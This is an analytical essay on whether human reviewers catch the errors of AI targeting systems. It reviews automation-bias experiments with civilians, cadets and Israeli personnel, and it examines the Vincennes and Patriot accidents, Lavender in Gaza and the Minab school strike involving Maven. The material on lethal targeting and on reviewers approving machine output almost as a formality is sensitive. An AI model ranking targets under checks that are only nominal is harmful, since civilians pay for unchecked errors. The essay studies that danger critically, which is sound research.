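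Many supporters of military AI accept much of this criticism but think armed forces can fix it. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) agrees that "human-in-the-loop" creates a false sense of security. But she argues that armed forces can manage over-reliance through testing, training, doctrine and better design, because they have unusually strong control over the people who use their equipment.

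Kahn's example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot must still monitor the launch closely. This shows that a force can give a person a sensible role without constant control. But each launch closely resembles the last, and the crew knows within seconds whether it worked. An analyst may learn months later, or never, that a target was a family's home, which makes it much harder to learn from mistakes.

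Forces could also hire more reviewers. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour's attention from three people would take 3,000 working hours, or 250 people on 12-hour shifts. The US military could easily provide that many, so approval need not be a formality even on a day like the first one in Iran. Hiring them would, however, give up much of the saving in staff that makes the software attractive. Recent American policy has favoured cuts instead. An official told The Economist that Hegseth had reduced the number of Pentagon staff working on protecting civilians by 90%.

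Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could give trained reviewers realistic targets, some of them wrong, and vary the time, the training and the evidence on the screen. If people missed most errors in 90 seconds but caught them in fifteen minutes, the problem would be the pace. If extra time helped only those who had independent images, the main problem would be information. The sceptics' best evidence would be well-trained people still approving most of the wrong targets with ample time and independent images. Kahn's side would need to show that training raises the share of errors caught and that the improvement lasts through months of routine work.

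A force's approval rate alone could not show whether human review is a formality. If reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations, they may have caught all 20 of the machine's errors, or they may have rejected 20 good targets and approved 50 bad ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Planting false targets in a live system would be dangerous, and Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures makes operators stop trusting it. Exercises avoid that danger, but people who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual. A second team could re-examine a random sample of real approvals, with more time and without being told that the first team had approved them.

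## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Experimenters write the machine's advice themselves, so they know when a person has approved a mistake. Since the 1990s they have found people who follow bad advice, people who distrust good advice and, in one Australian study, people who seem to ignore the advice entirely.

### The first experiments

Much of this research began in aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with simulated flight tasks, in which some participants had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events on their instruments that the aid failed to flag. They also followed the aid when it was wrong, even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without an aid monitored the instruments better, so the aid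 itself was causing some of the mistakes.

Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on automation bias for a medical informatics journal in 2012, and David Lyell and Enrico Coiera did so again in 2016. Kahn and colleagues quote the later review's finding that people consistently made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that checking an aid that is almost always right feels like wasted effort.

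Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because the two kinds of aid differed in steadiness as well as accuracy. Perhaps people would stay alert with an aid that is right just as often but fails in noticeable bursts. Whether accuracy or steadiness matters more, the finding is awkward for armed forces, which want targeting software to have both.

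### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

Few of the early experiments involved military decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft. Each aircraft was partly hidden, and participants had either seven or ten seconds to identify it.

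In most rounds, the participant then received a second opinion and could change the answer. The researchers attributed the opinion to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that this adviser's extensive testing and training was either complete or still going on. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. The measure of background combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience such as programming. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little become overconfident. The rate peaked close to the average background score, so the people most inclined to defer to the AI were fairly typical members of the public.

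But participants who changed their answers may have replaced a wrong answer with a right one, so the curve shows who takes advice without showing whether they take too much of it. Some better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. About half of their changes were improvements if they knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% if they knew a lot. Knowing about AI may have helped them judge when to take the advice.

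The task was also very hard for most participants. On average, they correctly identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is practically guessing has little reason to defend a first answer against an adviser with extensive training, so it seems harsh to call it bias when they defer. People who had identified all five practice aircraft changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who had identified none. This is consistent with skill giving operators grounds to disagree with a machine, although self-confidence alone could produce the same result.

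Participants also responded to information about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers most often for a human adviser when the adviser was described as fully tested, but were more willing to listen to the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. Learning that the AI had been extensively tested made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. If soldiers are similar, good test results may sway only those already inclined to use the system.

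### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for bias, they used only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against the guide.

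| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and fourth rows give rates for the same mistake, following wrong advice, but use different totals. Cadets made this mistake 20 times in 516 trials, or 3.9%. The advice was correct in about half of those trials, so the mistake was possible in only about 258, which gives a rate of about 8%. For civilians, 143 mistakes in about 796 trials with wrong advice gives a rate of about 18%. The published figures of 8.3% and 18.2% also take account of age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, but most of the difference between the rows comes from leaving out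 the trials with correct advice.

The adjusted figures are more useful for judging a human safeguard because they show how often people follow the machine's mistakes. Cadets followed the machine about one time in twelve when it was wrong, and civilians nearly one time in five.

The cadets' advantage may be larger than this. People can switch to a wrong answer only if their first answer was right, and cadets probably gave more right first answers. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets abandoned about 10% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and civilians about 35%. These are rough estimates, because in the practice rounds there was no time limit and nothing was hidden.

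The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to believe, probably because they include people whose first answer was right and who kept it when the AI agreed. Only about half of the advice was correct, so taken literally, the figures mean that both groups rejected about 90% of the correct advice they received. The analysis seems to include almost every trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the person's first answer. It contains 1,592 trials, and if 702 civilians each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 45% of them, there would be about 1,580.

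Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, but they still conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The data don't support that conclusion well. There is much stronger evidence for their finding that cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice.

Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while civilians changed theirs 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a label, even though their behaviour looks like calibrated reliance.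 In real life, that label may come from the company selling the system.

It isn't clear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and 14% of those in the study answered both quiz questions on the subject correctly, compared with 0.28% of the original 9,000 civilians. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the comparable civilians agreed. But in the statistical model, only being a cadet predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice; AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores did not. The cause could be military education, the way West Point selects its students, or cadets trying harder at a military task.

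The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians answered in 2022, before AI chatbots became common, and they came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Training experiments, which test people before and after a course, are a better way to measure the effects of teaching.

The design also left out errors of omission. Participants either received advice or moved on to the next aircraft, so nobody could overlook something because the machine had given no advice. Neither aircraft experiment can show how common such errors are.

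### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting decisions. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced on his blog (Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026).

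In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

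Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, thinks legal and ethical scholars have repeated the claim about rubber-stamping so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He is right that much of the literature relies on assumption. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

One of those limitations concerns what the experiment compared. The project's web page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a study of whether decision-makers defer more to AI or to human analysts, which is a different question from whether they catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose officers approve 90% of the strikes that colleagues propose and 80% of those that software proposes. By this test they are averse to the software, but if they can't tell its good proposals from its bad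 ones, they still approve 80% of its mistakes.

The gap could also come from participants trusting the intelligence officers too much. If the software and the officers were equally accurate, a participant who approved more of the officers' strikes might have judged the software with appropriate caution and the officers too leniently. That possibility is most worrying for strikes with high collateral damage, where the gap was widest. A force that responded by making its staff trust the software as much as they trust their colleagues might get more civilians killed.

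The same doubt applies to the extra information. According to the abstract, features that explain the AI's recommendation reduce aversion and encourage more thoughtful evaluation. If the software shows that it identified a house as a command post from a single phone call, an officer can ask who made the call. But three facts in favour of a strike may reassure an officer who ought to be worried. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI, and that designs that made users check the output independently worked best. To find out which effect is stronger in targeting, researchers would need to attach explanations to both wrong and right targets and count how many of each kind participants approved.

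### A simulated gun and labels that nobody used

Most of these studies asked people what they would decide, but *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, recorded when people fired. The researchers recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners operating a remote weapon. Each trainee moved a crosshair with a computer mouse while watching 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached friendly troops. They were to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

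In some clips the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and in others either a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Correct labels should have helped careful gunners make fewer mistakes, and wrong labels should have led over-reliant gunners to make more, but the researchers detected neither effect. The trainees seemed to trust their own eyes enough to ignore the labels.

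If soldiers ignore the software's labels, wrong labels do no harm, which is good for safety. But a force that bought the software to stop soldiers from shooting people who are holding cameras would have wasted its money. Dobos and colleagues note that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

The experiment included only 972 decisions. If a third of the clips had correct labels and a third had wrong ones, a difference of five percentage points in the share of correct decisions could easily have been due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that the labels would have no effect in battle. The trainees could also see the labelled objects for themselves, whereas an analyst looking at a blurred shape in a satellite image has much less evidence for checking the software's label.

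### What senior officers say they trust

Lieutenants and cadets may operate these systems, but more senior officers decide how far to rely on them. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending that college and the US Naval War College. His conjoint survey described imaginary systems with randomly varied features, to measure how much each feature affected the officers' answers. Lushenko (2026) reports in *AI, trust, and the war room* that officers were more willing to trust AI in strategic decisions if it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left humans some control and operated under international oversight. They also weighed the danger to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

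Lushenko argues that this contradicts scholars who claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, a summary of his survey work, he adds that the officers questioned the merits of teaming people with machines. The findings do count against the claim of uncritical deference. But the survey was about imaginary systems, so it didn't test whether officers catch a machine's mistakes. Officers can have sensible opinions about AI in general and still miss a specific error.

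The officers' preference for human control could even mean that nobody checks a system's output properly. A commander might trust the system because an analyst checks its output, while the analyst checks lightly because the commander trusts the system.

### When a stricter reviewer is worth having

The experiments measure two separate abilities: rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A strict reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the good ones. A trusting reviewer catches only 30% of the wrong ones but rejects just 1% of the good ones. Engineers then improve the system until only 10 nominations in 1,000 are wrong. (All these numbers are invented.)

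| Wrong nominations | Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Good targets rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | Strict | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| 100 | Trusting | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| 10 | None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | Strict | 3 | 99 | 102 |
| 10 | Trusting | 7 | 10 | 17 |

The strict reviewer makes the most mistakes in total with either system. This is consistent with research Lushenko cites, which found that people and machines together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. But the total gives the same weight to a bombed house and a missed rocket launcher. With the original system, the strict reviewer prevents 40 more wrongful strikes than the trusting one and rejects 81 more good targets, or about two for each wrongful strike prevented. With the improved system, the strict reviewer prevents only 4 more wrongful strikes and rejects 89 more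 good targets, or about 22 for each strike prevented.

If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, the strict reviewer is the better choice at first. After the software improves, the trusting reviewer is better, and the strict one does more harm than having no reviewer. If a wrongful strike is a hundred times as bad, the strict reviewer is better with both versions. The same habits can therefore be prudent with one version and excessive with the next, and reviewers can't know which unless someone tells them how often the current version is wrong where they are using it.

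The table assumes that a reviewer's habits stay the same when the software improves, but research on steadily accurate aids suggests that they won't. If the trusting reviewer became complacent and caught only 1 of the 10 remaining errors, the force would still attack 9 wrong targets, far fewer than the 70 before the improvement. Complacency is therefore a poor reason to keep worse software, but a reviewer who prevents only one wrongful strike in 1,000 nominations should not be described as an important safeguard.

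A large enough increase in the number of strikes would cancel the gain in accuracy. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If a force struck that many targets, the trusting reviewer would let through about 7 wrongful strikes a year with the traditional process, at the original error rate, and about 130 with the AI system, even at the improved rate. Shereshevsky himself worries that so many strikes, even if all were lawful, would cause far more destruction than armed forces could cause before.

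### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The aircraft experiments recorded whether people changed their answers. *Black Box Warfare* recorded whether they approved more strikes from one source than from another, and Lushenko asked what they would trust. An officer could say in a survey that AI makes him uneasy, approve fewer of its targets than of his colleagues', and still miss most of its mistakes. He would appear averse to AI in two of these studies and show automation bias in an experiment that planted errors.

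When people see the advice also matters. In the aircraft experiments, people answered before they saw the advice, and many may have wanted to defend their answer. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box at the same time as the vehicle, and may never form a separate opinion. The cadets' results could therefore overstate how well people in a targeting cell would resist wrong advice. A simple safeguard might be to have analysts record their own judgement of an image before the software shows its label. This would take more time, so it suits planned strikes better than urgent ones.

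Habit is another likely reason. The cadets took about 12 minutes to complete the survey, and roughly half of the advice they received was wrong. Analysts, by contrast, may spend months approving the output of a system that is nearly always right. The older research suggests that automation bias is strongest in those conditions, and none of the recent military studies reproduces them. *Black Box Warfare* found no automation bias, which is reassuring about officers who are new to a system but is little evidence about those who have used one for months.

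People also seem to rely less on a machine when they can check the answer themselves. The Australian trainees could see whether the stranger was holding a camera. In the aircraft experiments, participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, when less of the aircraft was visible. Targeting staff often depend on software because they can't see the target well or have too much video to watch. Face-matching researchers can study this problem more directly because they know which pairs of photographs show different people.

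Shereshevsky offers a more encouraging explanation, citing research that suggests people become reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in an air strike. If he is right, automation bias is less of a danger in targeting than the industrial and medical experiments suggest. His own result fits this, since the gap between human and machine sources was widest when more civilians were at risk. But the civilians in his experiment were imaginary, and participants could refuse a strike without consequences, which makes it easier to be careful.

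### From a survey to a battle

A survey doesn't reproduce the pressures of a real operation, such as a friendly unit waiting for the strike, a commander asking why the queue is growing, or fatigue after a 12-hour shift. A reader who commented on Schneier's post also wondered whether the Israeli personnel had behaved differently because they were under scrutiny. Some may have wanted to show that soldiers don't blindly obey computers.

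Real danger could make people rely on a machine more or less. Frightened soldiers might ignore the screen and trust their eyes, as the Australian trainees did in safety, or they might accept whatever answer seems likely to end the uncertainty fastest. Before their experiment, Kahn and colleagues thought the need for speed might make officers depend more on AI. Their time limits of seven and ten seconds put participants under some pressure, but far less than being shot at would.

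Anger may matter as much as fear. According to another reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare*, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. An army at war will have more vengeful people than an army at peace, and they may be quick to approve a machine's targets even if they don't trust machines. Someone looking only at the approvals might mistake their anger for automation bias, but better training about AI would not correct it.

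People in headquarters also influence each other's trust in AI. Lushenko notes that some users trust AI because they have watched others use it, and that leaders set the norms their subordinates follow. Kahn and colleagues add that an army's procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who followed them would approve wrong targets even without any personal bias. Experiments that test people one at a time can't detect these influences, and a cadet who did well at West Point might do no better than anyone else in a headquarters that expected staff to approve large numbers of targets quickly.

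## What human operators did in military accidents and AI-assisted strikes

Real operations have the fear, fatigue and group pressure that experiments lack. But the record of them is biased, because investigators write long reports about disasters and rarely about mistakes that somebody caught. On 2 July 1988, for instance, an American warship in the Persian Gulf warned away an Iranian fighter without firing, and few people remember it. The disasters below therefore can't show how often operators fail, but they show what the machine displayed, how people responded, how long they had, and whether better training would have helped. The two older cases involve software that followed fixed rules, and the two recent ones involve AI.

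### The airliner that was climbing

The day after that warning, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the crew fired two missiles at the airliner, which they thought was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. All 290 people on board died.

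Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons-control system, had tracked the airliner correctly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the flight. The aircraft climbed steadily from 900 to 13,500 feet and never descended before the missiles hit. A later account, Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, also contrasts the tapes with the crew's testimony.

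Operators could read the altitude on small displays at their consoles, but the four large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show it in real time. The tapes show what Aegis recorded, but analysts couldn't recover from them what the captain and two of those officers had called up on their own consoles.

The misidentification began with a transponder code. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). One operator selected the airliner as it left the airport, queried it, and briefly saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. But the area from which his device received replies did not move with the airliner. For almost 90 seconds it stayed on Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that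 label to the large screens, where it looked the same as other data.

One officer noticed that the aircraft was climbing, jumped up and told Captain Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark. Nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the figures to match. The inquiry also considered a simpler explanation, that he had read out the distance, which was falling, as the altitude. The captain's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude in front of him but passed on the false report without checking. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to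 people" he considered reliable.

The crew's memories added to the confusion. Several recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The inquiry concluded that one supervisor was remembering a real figure, but from 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling.

Another possible source of confusion was the track number, which operators use to call up an aircraft. Flight 655's number changed from 4474 to 4131 when Aegis matched the aircraft with a report from another American ship, USS Sides. A British warship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and someone on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up in the data link between the ships. Someone could still have read out figures for the wrong aircraft, but there is no evidence that this caused the reports of a dive.

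Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 12 away, which gained him more than a minute. In that time, false reports came in that the aircraft was diving, and nobody checked its altitude.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much those reports mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an attacker could have reached the ship even from 13,000 feet, and this aircraft was heading for it and not answering warnings. The investigating officer wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only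 on the information from Aegis.

The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it harmless. He was under less pressure because it was not heading for his ship, but his judgement shows that a trained officer could reach the right conclusion at the time.

With better training, the crew would probably have caught the false report that the aircraft was diving, though Rogers might still have fired. The adviser had served on the ship for five years and knew how to read the display. He needed practice at checking an alarming report from a trusted colleague while guns were firing and loose equipment was sliding off the desks. Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon promised changes to the displays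 and psychological testing for Aegis operators, but did not discipline anyone.

### A missile that was a Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It had detected the Tornado coming straight towards the battery and misidentified it, showing the crew the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and fired when they received no reply.

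The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. According to the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained and the inquiry describes them as fully trained, but they could have been both. Their course had focused on generic threats and taught them little about threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms.

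The IFF query was hardly an independent second check, because the software already counted a missing reply as a sign that an object was a missile. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have warned the airmen of such a fault. The same fault could therefore mislead both the software and its operators.

Other people had made the mistake more likely before the Tornado took off. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to include an aircraft descending to land. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much narrower, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

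Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed the system's crew. Training could have given the crew a reason to doubt the symbol, such as knowing how much less likely an Iraqi missile of this kind was than a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder. Stanislav Petrov had that sort of knowledge in 1983. But better training alone would not have been enough for a crew with one minute, a broad classification rule and no view of the surrounding airspace.

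A Patriot missile also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). The AI Incident Database, which reproduces the article, lists his death as a misclassification by the system, followed by a person's approval to fire. That entry has too little detail to establish how long the crew had to decide or whether they could have recognized the error.

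### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. Democracy Now! reported that the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

The investigation said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why someone was listed or examine the underlying intelligence. One officer, quoted in Longreads (2024), said that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. He described the human role as often a "rubber stamp". The widely quoted figure of 20 seconds is one officer's account of his own practice,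 and nobody has published an average for the whole army.

The army disputed the report. John wrote in *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza* that the army did not deny the tool existed but denied using AI to identify suspected terrorists. According to The Conversation, the army also said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Both accounts of the checking could be accurate, because the army was describing what its rules required and the officers were describing what they did. Their accounts of Lavender's purpose are harder to reconcile. Six anonymous officers may not represent every unit, but they had direct knowledge and were describing their own side's conduct. If the army kept logs of when each target appeared on a screen and when someone approved it, releasing them could settle how long the reviews took.

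According to Common Dreams, the officers knew that about 10% of the people Lavender marked did not belong to Hamas's military wing. If that rate held across all 37,000 people marked, the program was wrong about roughly 3,700 of them, though the army did not necessarily attack them all. One officer defended this margin of error by saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target".

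Checking that a target was male could catch only some of Lavender's mistakes. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 30 of those 100 were women. An officer who rejected every woman would still approve 70 men who were not militants. Spending longer on the same check would not catch these errors. The officer would need the underlying intelligence and an order that gave him time to read it.

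The rules on civilian deaths could matter more than Lavender's accuracy. The investigation found that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilians to be killed for each junior Hamas operative, according to L'Orient Today. At a 10% error rate, ten strikes that each killed one marked person and 15 bystanders would kill 151 civilians, including one wrongly marked. A perfectly accurate program would reduce that to 150. Fifteen was a reported limit, not an average, but the example shows how little accurate identification protects civilians when commanders accept so many bystander deaths. The investigation also described a system called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when marked people returned home, often to their families, according to The Conversation.

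If the officers' account is right, better training would have changed little. A skilled analyst might have noticed that the evidence against a particular man was weak, but commanders had decided that nobody needed to check. That decision could also explain why Shereshevsky and colleagues found no automation bias among Israeli personnel. An officer may distrust a program and still approve its targets because his superiors have told him to.

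### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

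The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the base, and that by 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. It also had its own website.

American forces used the Maven Smart System in the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no published evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself. US officials have told several news organisations that American missiles hit the school, but the government has said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

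Most explanations of how the school became a target come from unnamed officials. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They said the main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

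The same officials said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If the officials are right, the personnel made an error of omission, because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the information was sound.

A CNN report suggests almost the reverse. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". The two reports may concern different software or different people. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether staff trusted software that gave no warning, ignored warnings, or both.

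Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contract told Bloomberg that it makes the government responsible for data quality. If so, Palantir described its duties fairly, but that doesn't explain why trained users expected Maven to do more. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that the feature had already caught some anomalies. Palantir was evidently able to build such a check, and commanders could have asked for it before the war.

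According to Military Times, former officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with old data. That separates human error from the software's role too neatly. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some people created the error and others expected the software to find it. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in images would not have mattered, because the school was already mislabelled in the database it came from.

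The role of Claude, the Anthropic model that worked with Maven, is also uncertain. Military Times reported that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Neither account establishes that Claude was involved in selecting the school.

Nobody has published how long anyone spent reviewing this target. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, and that the order for an overwhelming first day had shortened the rest of the planning. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school before the strike. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory.

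A person who looked at a recent, detailed image could have seen the playground. In one 12-hour shift, 14 people could check such an image for each of 1,000 targets, spending ten minutes on each. Specialist knowledge would have helped less than making somebody responsible for looking. A lawyer or commander who saw only the database entry would have had no obvious reason to suspect a school, however good their training.

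UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has declined to comment on the UN report. Its own inquiry began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

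### Trusting the machine more, or less

| Case | What the machine showed | What people did | Time available | Would better training have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft, and one stray military code | Reported a dive and fired | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Probably, in exposing the false dive |
| Patriot (Tornado) | A missile approaching the battery | Believed it and fired | About 1 minute | Perhaps, along with narrower rules and better communications |
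| Lavender | People marked as militants, reportedly wrong 10% of the time | By one officer's account, checked for a man and approved | About 20 seconds, disputed | Little, without different orders |
| Minab | A military site; possibly also alerts about old intelligence | Approved the strike | Unknown | Only if someone had the task of checking |

Operators need to know which parts of a system to trust, because a general instruction to trust the machine more or less would help in some cases and do harm in others. An instruction to trust it more might have saved the passengers of Flight 655, but the Patriot crew already had that instruction, and it contributed to the deaths of two airmen. The Vincennes crew acted against Aegis's readings without consciously overruling them, because they believed one another and didn't look at the readings. A radar's measurement of altitude is usually better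 than a frightened colleague's report, but a symbol that depends on a broad classification rule may deserve much less confidence.

Final reviewers also differed in what they could have discovered. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was on the adviser's console. The Patriot crew could not see that the Tornado's transponder had failed, and they had not written the rule that classified the aircraft as a missile. An officer approving Lavender's targets could perhaps have asked for the underlying intelligence, but could not have read it in 20 seconds. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 warning was in a separate system, though anyone with a current image could have discovered the school without that warning.

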